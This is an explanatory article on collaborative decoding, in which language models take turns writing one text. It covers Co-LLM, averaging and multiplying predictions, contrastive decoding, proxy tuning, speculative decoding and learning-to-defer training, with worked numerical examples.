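# Collaborative decoding: how several language models take turns writing one text

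## How a language model writes, and how two can share one text

In collaborative decoding, two or more language models write a single answer, each supplying some of the words. For instance, a small model might write most of a reply about a medicine, while a larger model with medical training supplies only the names of the active ingredients. "Decoding" is the step that turns a model's predictions into words. The models collaborate at this step but remain separate.

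Two early versions of collaborative decoding appeared in February and March 2024. *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (2024) describes switching between a model trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions. *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Co-LLM, in which a small model learns from data when to hand over to a larger one. Most experiments use open models, which anyone can download, with at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable.

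### From prefix to next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Common English words are usually one token each, while rarer ones are split into several. In the output that Shen and colleagues print, the drug name "nivolumab" is split into "n", "iv", "ol" and "umab". A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. *Chapter 2 · Tokenization*, an online tutorial, puts the vocabulary of the open model Qwen3.5 at about 248,320 entries.

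The prompt and everything written so far make up the prefix. Given a prefix, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin work through the prefix "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words.

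| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The program that runs the model still has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". It produces the same text every time, and that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about a third of the time. The program can make the draw more or less random by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, as the last column shows.

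Sampling from the full list can occasionally spoil a sentence, because the thousands of unlikely tokens have a significant combined probability. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes two common ways to exclude these tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.75, only "all" and "the" would remain in the example.

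After "So long and thanks for all", the model gives the word "the" a probability of 0.77. Whatever method is used to choose the next token, the chosen token is added to the prefix and the model runs again. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

### Two writers, one prefix

A model's probabilities for the next token depend on the tokens already in the text, and are the same whether that model, another model or a person wrote those tokens. A second model can therefore take over at any point, and it needs only the prompt and the text so far.

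Shen and colleagues give this a compact notation. Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for the prefix before it. A further variable, $z_t$, names the model that writes token $t$. With two models, $z_t = 0$ stands for the controller, the model that decides who writes next, and $z_t = 1$ for the assistant, a model that the controller can call on and that is usually larger or more specialised. The probability of a whole text together with its sequence of writers is then

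$$P(x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t \mid x_{<t}) \; P_{z_t}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Each position contributes two factors: the probability of choosing a particular writer given the prefix, and the probability that this writer assigns to the token. Decoding follows the same order. The program settles $z_t$, runs the chosen model on the prefix, and takes that model's top token. In this design the choice of writer depends only on the text so far, and not on who wrote the earlier tokens. (Notation varies between papers: *Select to Think* (2026) has $g_t$ for the writer and reserves $z_t$ for the logits.)

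One of Shen and colleagues' own examples concerns the ingredients of the drug Opdualag, with Llama-7B as controller and Meditron-70B, a model with extra biomedical training, as assistant. Shortened, the answer comes to twelve tokens. Suppose that Meditron writes the names of the ingredients and Llama writes the rest:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
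| Token | Opdu | alag | contains | n | iv | ol | umab | and | rel | at | lim | ab |
| Writer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At position 4 the prefix is the question plus "Opdualag contains". The controller defers, meaning that it hands the next token to the assistant, Meditron, whose top token, "n", joins the text. At position 8 Llama resumes from "Opdualag contains nivolumab" just as if it had produced the name itself. A turn is a stretch that one model writes before another may take over, and this sentence has four. Its deferral rate, the share of tokens from the assistant, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. If Llama could finish each name correctly once the opening piece was in place, Meditron would need to supply only "n" and "rel", and the deferral rate would be 17%.

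Sharing a text is easiest when both models split it into tokens in the same way. *FutureBridge* (2026), a recent token-by-token method, requires this. Models with different vocabularies have to exchange plain text, which each model then splits into its own tokens. This is awkward if a turn ends in the middle of a word.

A model that can continue another model's text may not continue it well. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection of school and college mathematics. One model wrote a full solution, which the researchers cut off at 25%, 50% or 75% of its accumulated log-probability. This measure tracks the first model's confidence rather than the length of the text. They then gave the question and the unfinished solution to a weaker model to complete. All four models were instruction-tuned, and the figures are percentages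 of correct final answers.

| Started by (score alone) | Finished by (score alone) | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1) | Gemma-3-1B (36.3) | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1) | Llama-3.1-8B (47.8) | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8) | Gemma-3-1B (36.3) | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8) | Llama-3.1-8B (47.8) | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

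Longer prefixes helped in every pairing, but no pair reached the score of the model that started. Llama-3.1-8B even did worse when given the first quarter of another model's solution than when it worked from scratch. Lu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to differences between model families. That doesn't fit well with their own results, in which Llama-3.1-8B did better at every cut when it continued Gemma-3-4B's solutions than when it continued those of the larger Llama model. The quality of the opening may matter more than model family, since Gemma-3-4B was also the better solver.

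The task matters too. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that partial reasoning often helps a receiving model that is allowed to continue reasoning. When the receiver had to answer at once, its accuracy on competition mathematics and logic puzzles stayed low until it was given most of the reasoning.

Models that share a prefix also inherit each other's mistakes. Shen and colleagues show a recipe in which one bad token leads to an endless list of chopped herbs, and their method cannot go back and delete that token. Sharing a text also requires a good rule for choosing which model writes next. When they let a coin toss choose between a Llama-7B trained for the task and an untuned Llama-70B, the pair solved 17.0% of a sample of grade-school maths problems, while a Llama-7B trained for the task solved 34.5% on its own.

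### How long, who decides, and with what access

Methods differ most visibly in the length of a turn. The shortest turn is a single token, as in *FutureBridge*, where the small model hands over at certain points, receives one token, and resumes. A turn can also be a longer segment, such as 50 tokens or a sentence, or it can run to the end of the answer, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Short turns can provide help only where it is needed. Long turns require fewer handovers and let each model complete an idea in its own style, but the assistant also writes many tokens that the controller could have handled.

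Methods differ in how they set $z_t$. In Co-LLM, the controller sets it using a small addition to its own network. Other methods use a router, a separate small network that chooses which model writes, and the method in the critical-tokens paper of February 2024 uses a trained classifier. A fixed rule can also set $z_t$ without any training. According to *Select to Think*, the usual trigger is an uncertainty threshold, so the large model writes the token when the small model's probabilities are too evenly spread.

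The remaining choice is the level of access to the assistant, which often determines which models a researcher can use. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts collaboration between models by what the models exchange. At the API level, a system only picks which model to call through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. At the text level, one model's output becomes another's input. Logit-level methods work with the scores for each possible next token, and weight-level methods work with the models' parameters. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) still classifies routing as API-level collaboration and debate between models as text-level collaboration.

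The practical question for turn-taking is whether the assistant must supply text, token probabilities or weights. Training Co-LLM requires the probability that the assistant assigns to each correct token, but not the assistant's weights, so the assistant can run on someone else's computer. Access to weights allows other methods, such as averaging the parameters of several models into one. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* that such merging works only for models with the same architecture and compatible parameters, typically ones that started from the same pretrained model. Merging therefore fails for Llama and Qwen, whereas turn-taking doesn't require models to match in this way.

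Even text-only access requires an assistant that will continue a half-written reply if models are to take turns in the middle of an answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once documented a way to do this: a developer supplied the opening of the reply, and Claude carried on from there. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a maker of agent software. It has also become harder to change text that a model has already reasoned about. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later one. A developer can still paste an unfinished answer into the prompt and ask the model to continue it, much as Lu, Zhang and colleagues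 did with open models, but the model then writes a new reply, which may not pick up at the exact token where the old text stopped.

### Query routing and cascades

Turn-taking is easy to confuse with two older and more widely used ways of combining models, both of which Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. Query routing chooses one model per question and sends it the whole question. RouteLLM, for example, uses human votes between chatbot answers to estimate how likely a strong model is to beat a weak one on a given question. In the notation above, a query router chooses $z_1$ and keeps that value to the end. It also has little information to use, since, as *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out, such routers choose a model before any response exists.

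A cascade runs a cheap model first, judges the finished answer, and escalates to a more capable model if the answer seems poor. FrugalGPT, an early cascade that Feng and colleagues describe, trains a separate model to predict the quality of a response and escalates when the score falls below a threshold. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) also separates the approaches by timing, with routers choosing a model before generation and cascades accepting or escalating after it. Many working systems use both routing and cascading.

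For the Opdualag sentence, a query router that picked Meditron would have it write all twelve tokens. A cascade would let Llama write a complete answer, perhaps with the wrong ingredients, then discard it and have Meditron write another twelve tokens. With turn-taking, the models write twelve tokens in total, eight of them Meditron's, and the text keeps Llama's sound opening.

### What counts as success

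People combine models for different reasons, and a result can succeed by one standard and fail by another. If the aim is better answers, the pair has to give better answers than its stronger model does alone. *Enhancing LLM collaboration for smarter, more efficient solutions*, an MIT article by Shipps about Co-LLM, describes a question about extinct bears, where a general model drafts the reply and an expert model supplies the year a species died out. This is an improvement only if the expert model would have given a worse reply by itself.

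If the aim is to save computing, a score somewhat below the large model's is acceptable as long as the savings justify the loss. Beating the small model proves little. A query router or a cascade that uses the same amount of computing is a tougher and fairer comparison.

Another aim is to combine skills that no single available model has. Feng and colleagues cite public leaderboards from November 2024, when a version of Gemini led on following instructions, GPT-4o on question answering and mathematical reasoning, and a fine-tuned InternLM on a set of textual and algorithmic puzzles. They concede that a single future model might close such gaps, and models have improved a great deal since. A pair built for this purpose should therefore do what neither member can do alone, and should also perform comparably to a single model trained in both skills, where one exists.

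The best pairing in Lu, Zhang and colleagues' experiment did worse than one of its two models working alone. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.8% when it finished Gemma-3-4B's solutions, 16 points above its own score. But the right baseline is Gemma-3-4B alone, which scored 68.1% with about half as many parameters, so the handover improved neither accuracy nor efficiency.

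## Taking turns compared with blending predictions and with speculative decoding

With query routers and cascades, a single model writes each finished answer. Several other methods combine models at the token level, as turn-taking does, and researchers often discuss them together. *Fast and Slow Generating* (2024), for example, puts speculative decoding, contrastive decoding and proxy tuning in one framework and sorts them by whether the large model intervenes in the small model's writing or the other way round.

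Turn-taking, defined narrowly, means that each token comes from a single model. Other models may influence which model writes it, but they don't change that model's probabilities or check the token afterwards. Blending mixes the probabilities of several models before the program picks a token. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and a large model checks each one. A mixture-of-experts is a single model, only part of which runs for each token.

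### Averaging and multiplying

The simplest blend is a weighted average. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, write it as

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \, P_i(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Averaging works best if the models make different mistakes, which then partly cancel out, and if no model is much weaker than the others. The main alternative is to multiply:

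$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{w_i}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Because softmax turns logits into powers of *e*, multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding logits. One model can rule out a token by giving it a probability near zero, so multiplying is suitable only if every model is competent to judge every token. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore describe products as seeking consensus and averages as seeking coverage in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*.

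Suppose that two models have to choose between three tokens, and that both count equally.

| Token | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

When the models take turns under greedy decoding, model 1 writes A and model 2 writes B, so even a perfect controller could not make the pair write C. Averaging and multiplying both select C, which is a close second for each model. Averaging does so whenever model 1's weight is between 0.25 and 0.75.

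Blending, by contrast, can fail when only one model favors the correct token. Suppose that after "nivolumab and" in the Opdualag sentence, Llama gives the correct "rel" a probability of 0.001 and a wrong token 0.9, while Meditron gives them 0.6 and 0.3. An equal average gives the wrong token 0.60 and the correct one 0.30, and multiplying the probabilities favors the wrong token by a far larger margin. Turn-taking gets the name right as long as the controller defers to Meditron.

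If the program samples instead of taking the top token, much of the difference between taking turns and blending disappears. If it picks one of the two models in the table by coin toss, then draws a token from that model, C comes up 40% of the time, just as it would from the average. Fu and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for any number of models and any weights. Their method runs one model per token instead of all of them, and was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as ordinary averaging. They conclude that averaging is the simplest kind of token-level routing, with a router that ignores the text. Feng and colleagues also connect the two, but they treat token-level routing as a blend in which one model receives all the weight.

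The equivalence fails under greedy decoding, where averaging always produces C and turn-taking never does. When designing Co-LLM, Shen and colleagues could have weighted each model's probabilities by the chance that it should write next, then taken the top token of the blend. That would have required running every model at every position, so Co-LLM first chooses which model will write the next token.

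Averaging can improve answers when the models are about equally good. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, Fu and colleagues measured 79.8% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 79.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and averaging their predictions gave 83.1%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the maths model scored 39.5% and the general one 66.8%, and averaging gave 66.1%. These scores probably overstate the method's performance a little, because Fu and colleagues searched for the best weights and reported the results at those weights.

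Chan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to be sceptical of averaging. Sampling from an average of two models' distributions over whole texts is equivalent to picking one model at random to write the entire answer. The expected accuracy is then the weighted mean of the two models' accuracies, which cannot exceed the better model's. Chan and colleagues use this to explain why token-level averaging does badly when the models differ greatly in skill, but the proof covers only whole texts. Averaging at each token can produce answers that neither model would have written, and the 83.1% on GSM8K is above both members' scores.

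In their own tests with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, consensus-seeking blends such as the product did better than token-level averaging. Part of that advantage may come from their search procedure, which develops ten candidate texts at once and shifts effort towards the promising ones. But these blends still tended to do better than the others when every blend used this procedure.

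The search matters because multiplying predictions one token at a time doesn't account for the tokens that come later. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting predictions to find people who are both. Multiplying token by token put too much probability on "a great guy" and too little on "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next token after either opening. As a check, the researchers scored the same completions after "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores correlated at 0.96 with the product of whole-text probabilities, but at only 0.09 with the token-by-token product.

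Some recent methods blend predictions only where it seems useful. In *When to Ensemble* (2025), one model drafts the text. At selected positions, a token chosen from the average of all the models' predictions replaces the draft token, and the drafter then resumes, so in effect it takes turns with a blend. The method can also use a geometric mean, a form of the product, because an average becomes too flat when models split the same word into different tokens.

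### Subtracting a weaker model

A blend can also count a model's preferences against a token. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced a method that compares a large "expert" with a small "amateur" and scores each token by

$$\log P_{\text{expert}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{amateur}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Contrastive decoding assumes that small models have the same faults as large ones, such as repetition and drifting off topic, but more severely. Subtracting the small model's predictions (the amateur's) from the large model's (the expert's) should therefore remove these faults and keep what only the expert has learned. In one example, the expert gives a high probability to repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and a probability of only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". Contrastive decoding scores "1961" much higher than the repetitions.

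The score is unreliable for very unlikely tokens. In the same example, the expert assigns the nonsensical "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, but the amateur's probability is tens of thousands of times smaller, so the token gets the highest score. Li and colleagues therefore exclude every token whose probability under the expert is less than a tenth of that of the expert's most likely token.

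Human judges preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling. In these tests, expert models of up to 13 billion parameters continued news articles, encyclopedia entries and stories. The case is weaker for maths. When Shen and colleagues subtracted Llama-7B's predictions from Llama-70B's, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 13.5% to 11.5%. The test may be somewhat unfair because they had to use a larger amateur model than an earlier study had recommended, but they also doubt that a suitable amateur exists for mathematical reasoning. Newer versions often do without a second model. According to Feng and colleagues, the amateur's predictions can come from the same model with part of the context withheld, or from one of its earlier layers.

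Proxy tuning uses subtraction for a different purpose: to make a large pretrained model, trained only to predict text, behave as if someone had also trained it to follow instructions. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, do this with two small models, one tuned and one not. With $s$ for a model's logits, the blend is

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\left[\, s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}} \,\right]$$

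If tuning made the small model twice as likely to write a token, relative to the alternatives, the formula makes the large model twice as likely to write it too. The method assumes that tuning would have changed the large model's predictions in the same way as it did the small model's. It doesn't need access to the large model's weights, but its original form requires all three models to share a vocabulary.

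With 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as the small pair, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the pretrained Llama-2-70B and its official chat version, averaged over five measures. That average hides a large spread:

| Measure (%) | 7B, tuned | 70B, untuned | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Grade-school maths | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
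| Truthful and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

The method closed only about half of the gap on maths but more than closed it on truthfulness, which made up for some of the shortfall. Liu and colleagues found that it most influenced words of reasoning and style, which fits the common view that this kind of tuning changes a model's manner more than its knowledge. Their results for programming were less encouraging, as a large model steered by a small code model usually did no better than the small code model alone.

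Proxy tuning assumes that a correction learned by a small model transfers to a large one. Shen and colleagues tested this by steering Llemma-34B, a model with extra training on mathematics, with two pairs of small models. It scored 58.5% on GSM8K with a pair based on Llemma-7B, but only 30.0% with a pair based on the general-purpose Llama-7B. The correction seems to transfer well only when the large model has similar pretraining to the small one.

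The models no longer need to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts each model's predictions into probabilities for single bytes, the units in which computers store text. With this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama-3.1-8B, which then consistently beat both its untuned version and the small tuned model.

### Speculative decoding

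Speculative decoding also uses tokens from two models, but it aims to produce the large model's own output faster. Large models spend most of their running time fetching parameters from memory, so checking several tokens together takes about as long as generating one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) use this in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* by having a small draft model propose a few tokens, which the large target model checks in a single run. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind independently developed the same method, described in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

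Write $q(x)$ for the draft model's probability for a token and $p(x)$ for the target's. The program goes through the proposed tokens in order and keeps each one with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from

$$p'(x) = \frac{\max(0,\; p(x) - q(x))}{\sum_{y} \max(0,\; p(y) - q(y))}$$

This distribution contains only tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, a draft distribution of (0.6, 0.4) and a target distribution of (0.3, 0.7):

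| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Target probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance of being kept, if proposed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Proposed and kept | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Written as a replacement | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The draft model proposes A 60% of the time, and the program rejects half of those proposals. It always replaces a rejected A with B, because B is the only token with a higher probability under the target model than under the draft model. The resulting probabilities match the target distribution exactly.

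The same argument works for any two distributions. A token is proposed and kept with probability $\min(p, q)$. The overall chance of a rejection equals the denominator of $p'$, so replacements add $\max(0, p - q)$, for a total of $p$. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof from one token to a whole sequence. The result depends on drawing replacements from $p'$. If the program drew them from the target's full distribution instead, A would appear 39% of the time (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3) instead of 30%. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that many systems still use this approximation.

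Since the exact method preserves the target's distribution, it cannot make answers better or worse on average. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by pairing the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with a 4-billion-parameter draft model. On a set of programming problems, Chinchilla scored 45.1% alone and 47.0% with the draft model, a difference they attributed to chance, while the time per token fell from 14.1 to 5.73 milliseconds. A poor draft model only makes the process slower. Likewise, a draft model's special knowledge can't improve the output. If Meditron drafted the Opdualag sentence for Llama to check, the correct ingredients would appear only as often as if Llama had written the sentence alone.

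The saving depends on how often the program keeps the draft tokens. In the example above it keeps 70% of them. If that rate, $\alpha$, holds throughout and the draft model proposes $\gamma$ tokens at a time, each run of the target yields on average

$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma + 1}}{1 - \alpha}$$

tokens, according to Leviathan and colleagues. With three proposals at a time that comes to 2.53 tokens. The total amount of arithmetic nevertheless rises to about 1.58 times the usual figure, even if the draft model costs nothing, because the target also does work on tokens that the program then rejects.

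Shen and colleagues remark that Co-LLM can be seen as a form of speculative decoding, since the small model may write several tokens before the large one runs. The resemblance is loose because the large model in Co-LLM never checks those tokens, so the pair can do better or worse than the large model alone. Some speculative methods deliberately give up the guarantee of matching the target model's output distribution so that they can improve on that model. For example, the method in *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (Su, Zhang and He, 2025) can score above its target model.

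Speculative decoding has become a standard way to speed up models, though the draft often no longer comes from an independent model. A guide from vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running language models, describes prediction modules built into the target, separate drafters, and draft networks that take input from the target. LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025) reports that on Google's Vertex AI service, adding a component 2–5% of the target's size makes decoding two to three times as fast.

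### Mixture-of-experts

The experts in a "mixture-of-experts" model are parts of one network, although the name suggests a team of specialist models. A typical design divides some of the network's layers into several blocks, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token, so the model can have many parameters without using all of them at every step. An expert can't write anything on its own because it needs the layers around it to turn its output into a word.

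Shen and colleagues also point to differences in training. Developers usually train all the experts together on the same data and need full access to every one of them, whereas turn-taking can use a finished assistant as it is. This difference has narrowed, since Feng and colleagues describe systems whose developers train the experts separately on different subjects and then join them with further training. The result is still a single model that can't be split back into independent models.

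Individual contributions are also harder to trace in a mixture-of-experts than in turn-taking. In turn-taking, one model produces each token, so a reader can mark the assistant's contributions in the text. A mixture-of-experts can select different experts at each layer, so a single token may involve many combinations of experts. The two techniques can be used together. Shen and colleagues used Mixtral-8×7B, a mixture-of-experts, as the assistant to an ordinary Mistral-7B, with Mixtral counting as one model in the turn-taking.

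### Counting model calls

The methods also differ in how often they run each model. Let $L$ be the number of tokens in the answer and $f$ the deferral rate. The last column shows the formulas' values for the twelve-token Opdualag sentence, in which eight tokens come from the assistant.

| Method | Large-model calls | Small-model calls | Opdualag sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-LLM | $fL$ | $L$ | 8 large, 12 small |
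| Averaging, multiplying or contrastive decoding, with one model of each size | $L$ | $L$ | 12 large, 12 small |
| Proxy tuning | $L$ | $2L$ | 12 large, 24 small |

Co-LLM's controller has to run at every position, even when it defers to the large model, because its own network makes that decision. All of the saving comes from calling the large model less often, so it grows as the deferral rate falls.

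Speculative decoding is harder to compare because one call to the large model covers several positions. With the acceptance rate of 70% and three proposals at a time, twelve tokens would take about five calls to the large model and fourteen to the small one on average. Speculative decoding could therefore use fewer large-model calls than Co-LLM does at a high deferral rate, although each call involves more arithmetic.

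Turn-taking saves large-model calls only if the program chooses which model writes the next token before it runs the assistant. Shen and colleagues also tried a rule that runs both models at every position and keeps whichever top token has the higher probability. Each token still comes from one model, but the rule needs $L$ calls to each model, as many as averaging.

These counts leave out catching up. An assistant that has been idle for twenty tokens must process all twenty before it can write the next one. It can process them in a single run, which Fu and colleagues say takes about as long as generating one token, for the same reason that checking a draft is fast.

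## Learning when to hand over, without labels

To call the large model less often, a controller has to predict from the prefix alone whether the assistant would write the next token better. Ordinary supervised training would need examples of good handovers, and nobody has any, though correct answers are plentiful. A pharmacist could mark the drug names in the Opdualag sentence as difficult, but could hardly say which pieces of "relatlimab" Llama-7B would get wrong, and the marks would go out of date once Llama-7B was trained further.

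Shen and colleagues at MIT developed Co-LLM, which learns from correct answers alone when one model should hand over to another. Later papers on learned turn-taking build on Co-LLM or compare their methods with it. Its method for learning without labels comes from an older theory about when a program should pass a case to a human expert.

### Passing cases to an expert

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the theory to Chow's 1970 study of classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for a wrong answer, the classifier should answer only when its answer is at least 80% likely to be right. In learning to defer, the declined cases go to an expert, who also makes mistakes. For example, a hospital might let a program read the clear chest X-rays and send the rest to a radiologist.

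Mozannar and Sontag prove that the pair makes the fewest errors if the program defers whenever

$$\max_{y} P(y \mid x) \;\le\; P(\text{expert correct} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the case and $y$ ranges over the possible answers. If the likeliest diagnosis has a probability of 70% and radiologists get 80% of similar images right, the radiologist should decide.

An obvious way to apply the rule is to train the classifier by itself, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and let the more confident of the two decide. This works if the classifier is flexible enough to learn any pattern. Mozannar and Sontag's counterexample has two groups of cases, an expert who is always right about the larger group, and a classifier that can only separate the answers with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, its line has to serve both groups and will probably suit neither. Training it together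 with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. A small language model paired with a much larger one is in a similar position, since it can't learn everything the larger model can do.

Joint training needs a loss, a number that training tries to reduce, and the exact form of the loss determines how far the classifier can specialise. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For a case that the expert gets right, their loss is

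$$-\log p_{\text{correct}} - \log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so this loss is lowest when each is one half. The classifier therefore still incurs a penalty for missing an answer that the expert would have supplied. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, removed the penalty by adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$-2 \log\left(p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{defer}}\right)$$

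Any split that adds up to 1 now gives a loss of zero, and the classifier can give up on cases that the expert handles well. It remained an open problem whether minimising this loss, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, always leads to the best deferral rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) took up this problem.

Lang and Sontag also worked on Co-LLM, which extends the construction from classification to text generation. A large language model replaces the expert, and the controller decides at every token instead of once per case.

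### Training on correct text alone

The probability of a text together with its sequence of writers is a product over positions. Since the writers are unknown, Co-LLM sums that probability over every possible sequence of writers. The twelve-token Opdualag sentence has $2^{12}$, or 4,096, such sequences. But the choice of writer depends only on the text so far, so the sum equals a product of twelve smaller sums, each with one term for the controller and one for the assistant.

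For a single token of a correct answer, let $c$ be the controller's probability for that token, $a$ the assistant's, and $d$ the probability of deferring. The pair's probability for the token is the marginal

$$m = (1-d)\,c + d\,a$$

and training increases $\log m$ at every position in the answer. It can do so by improving the controller's own prediction, or by shifting $d$ towards whichever model already predicts the token better.

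The controller computes $d$ from a score $s$, the deferral logit, using the sigmoid function $d = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The slope of this function is $d(1-d)$, so the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction training moves $s$, is

$$\frac{\partial \log m}{\partial s} = \frac{(a-c)\,d\,(1-d)}{m}$$

There is a simpler way to write it. Suppose that the pair had produced the correct token by drawing a writer at random and then drawing a token from that writer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant wrote it is

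$$r = \frac{d\,a}{m}$$

Subtracting $d$ gives $d(a-m)/m$. Because $a-m = (1-d)(a-c)$, this is the same expression as before:

$$\frac{\partial \log m}{\partial s} = r - d$$

Here $d$ is the prior probability of deferring, before the correct token is known, and $r$ is the posterior probability that the assistant was the writer, given that token. The gradient is the posterior minus the prior, so $r$ acts as a soft label derived from the two models' own probabilities.

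Suppose the controller gives the correct token "rel" a probability of 0.1, the assistant gives it 0.6, and the deferral probability is 0.2. The token's marginal probability is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The assistant contributes 0.12 of this, so the posterior probability of deferral is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. The gradient is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so training makes deferral more likely after similar prefixes.

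| Situation | Controller $c$ | Assistant $a$ | Prior $d$ | Marginal $m$ | Posterior $r$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant better | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Controller better | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| Equally good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both poor | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Assistant better, low prior | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.06 | +0.05 |

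For a given $d$, only the ratio of $a$ to $c$ matters. When both models are poor, the gradient is as large as in the first example, even though neither model would write the correct token under greedy decoding. The last row shows that a controller that almost never defers is slow to start learning.

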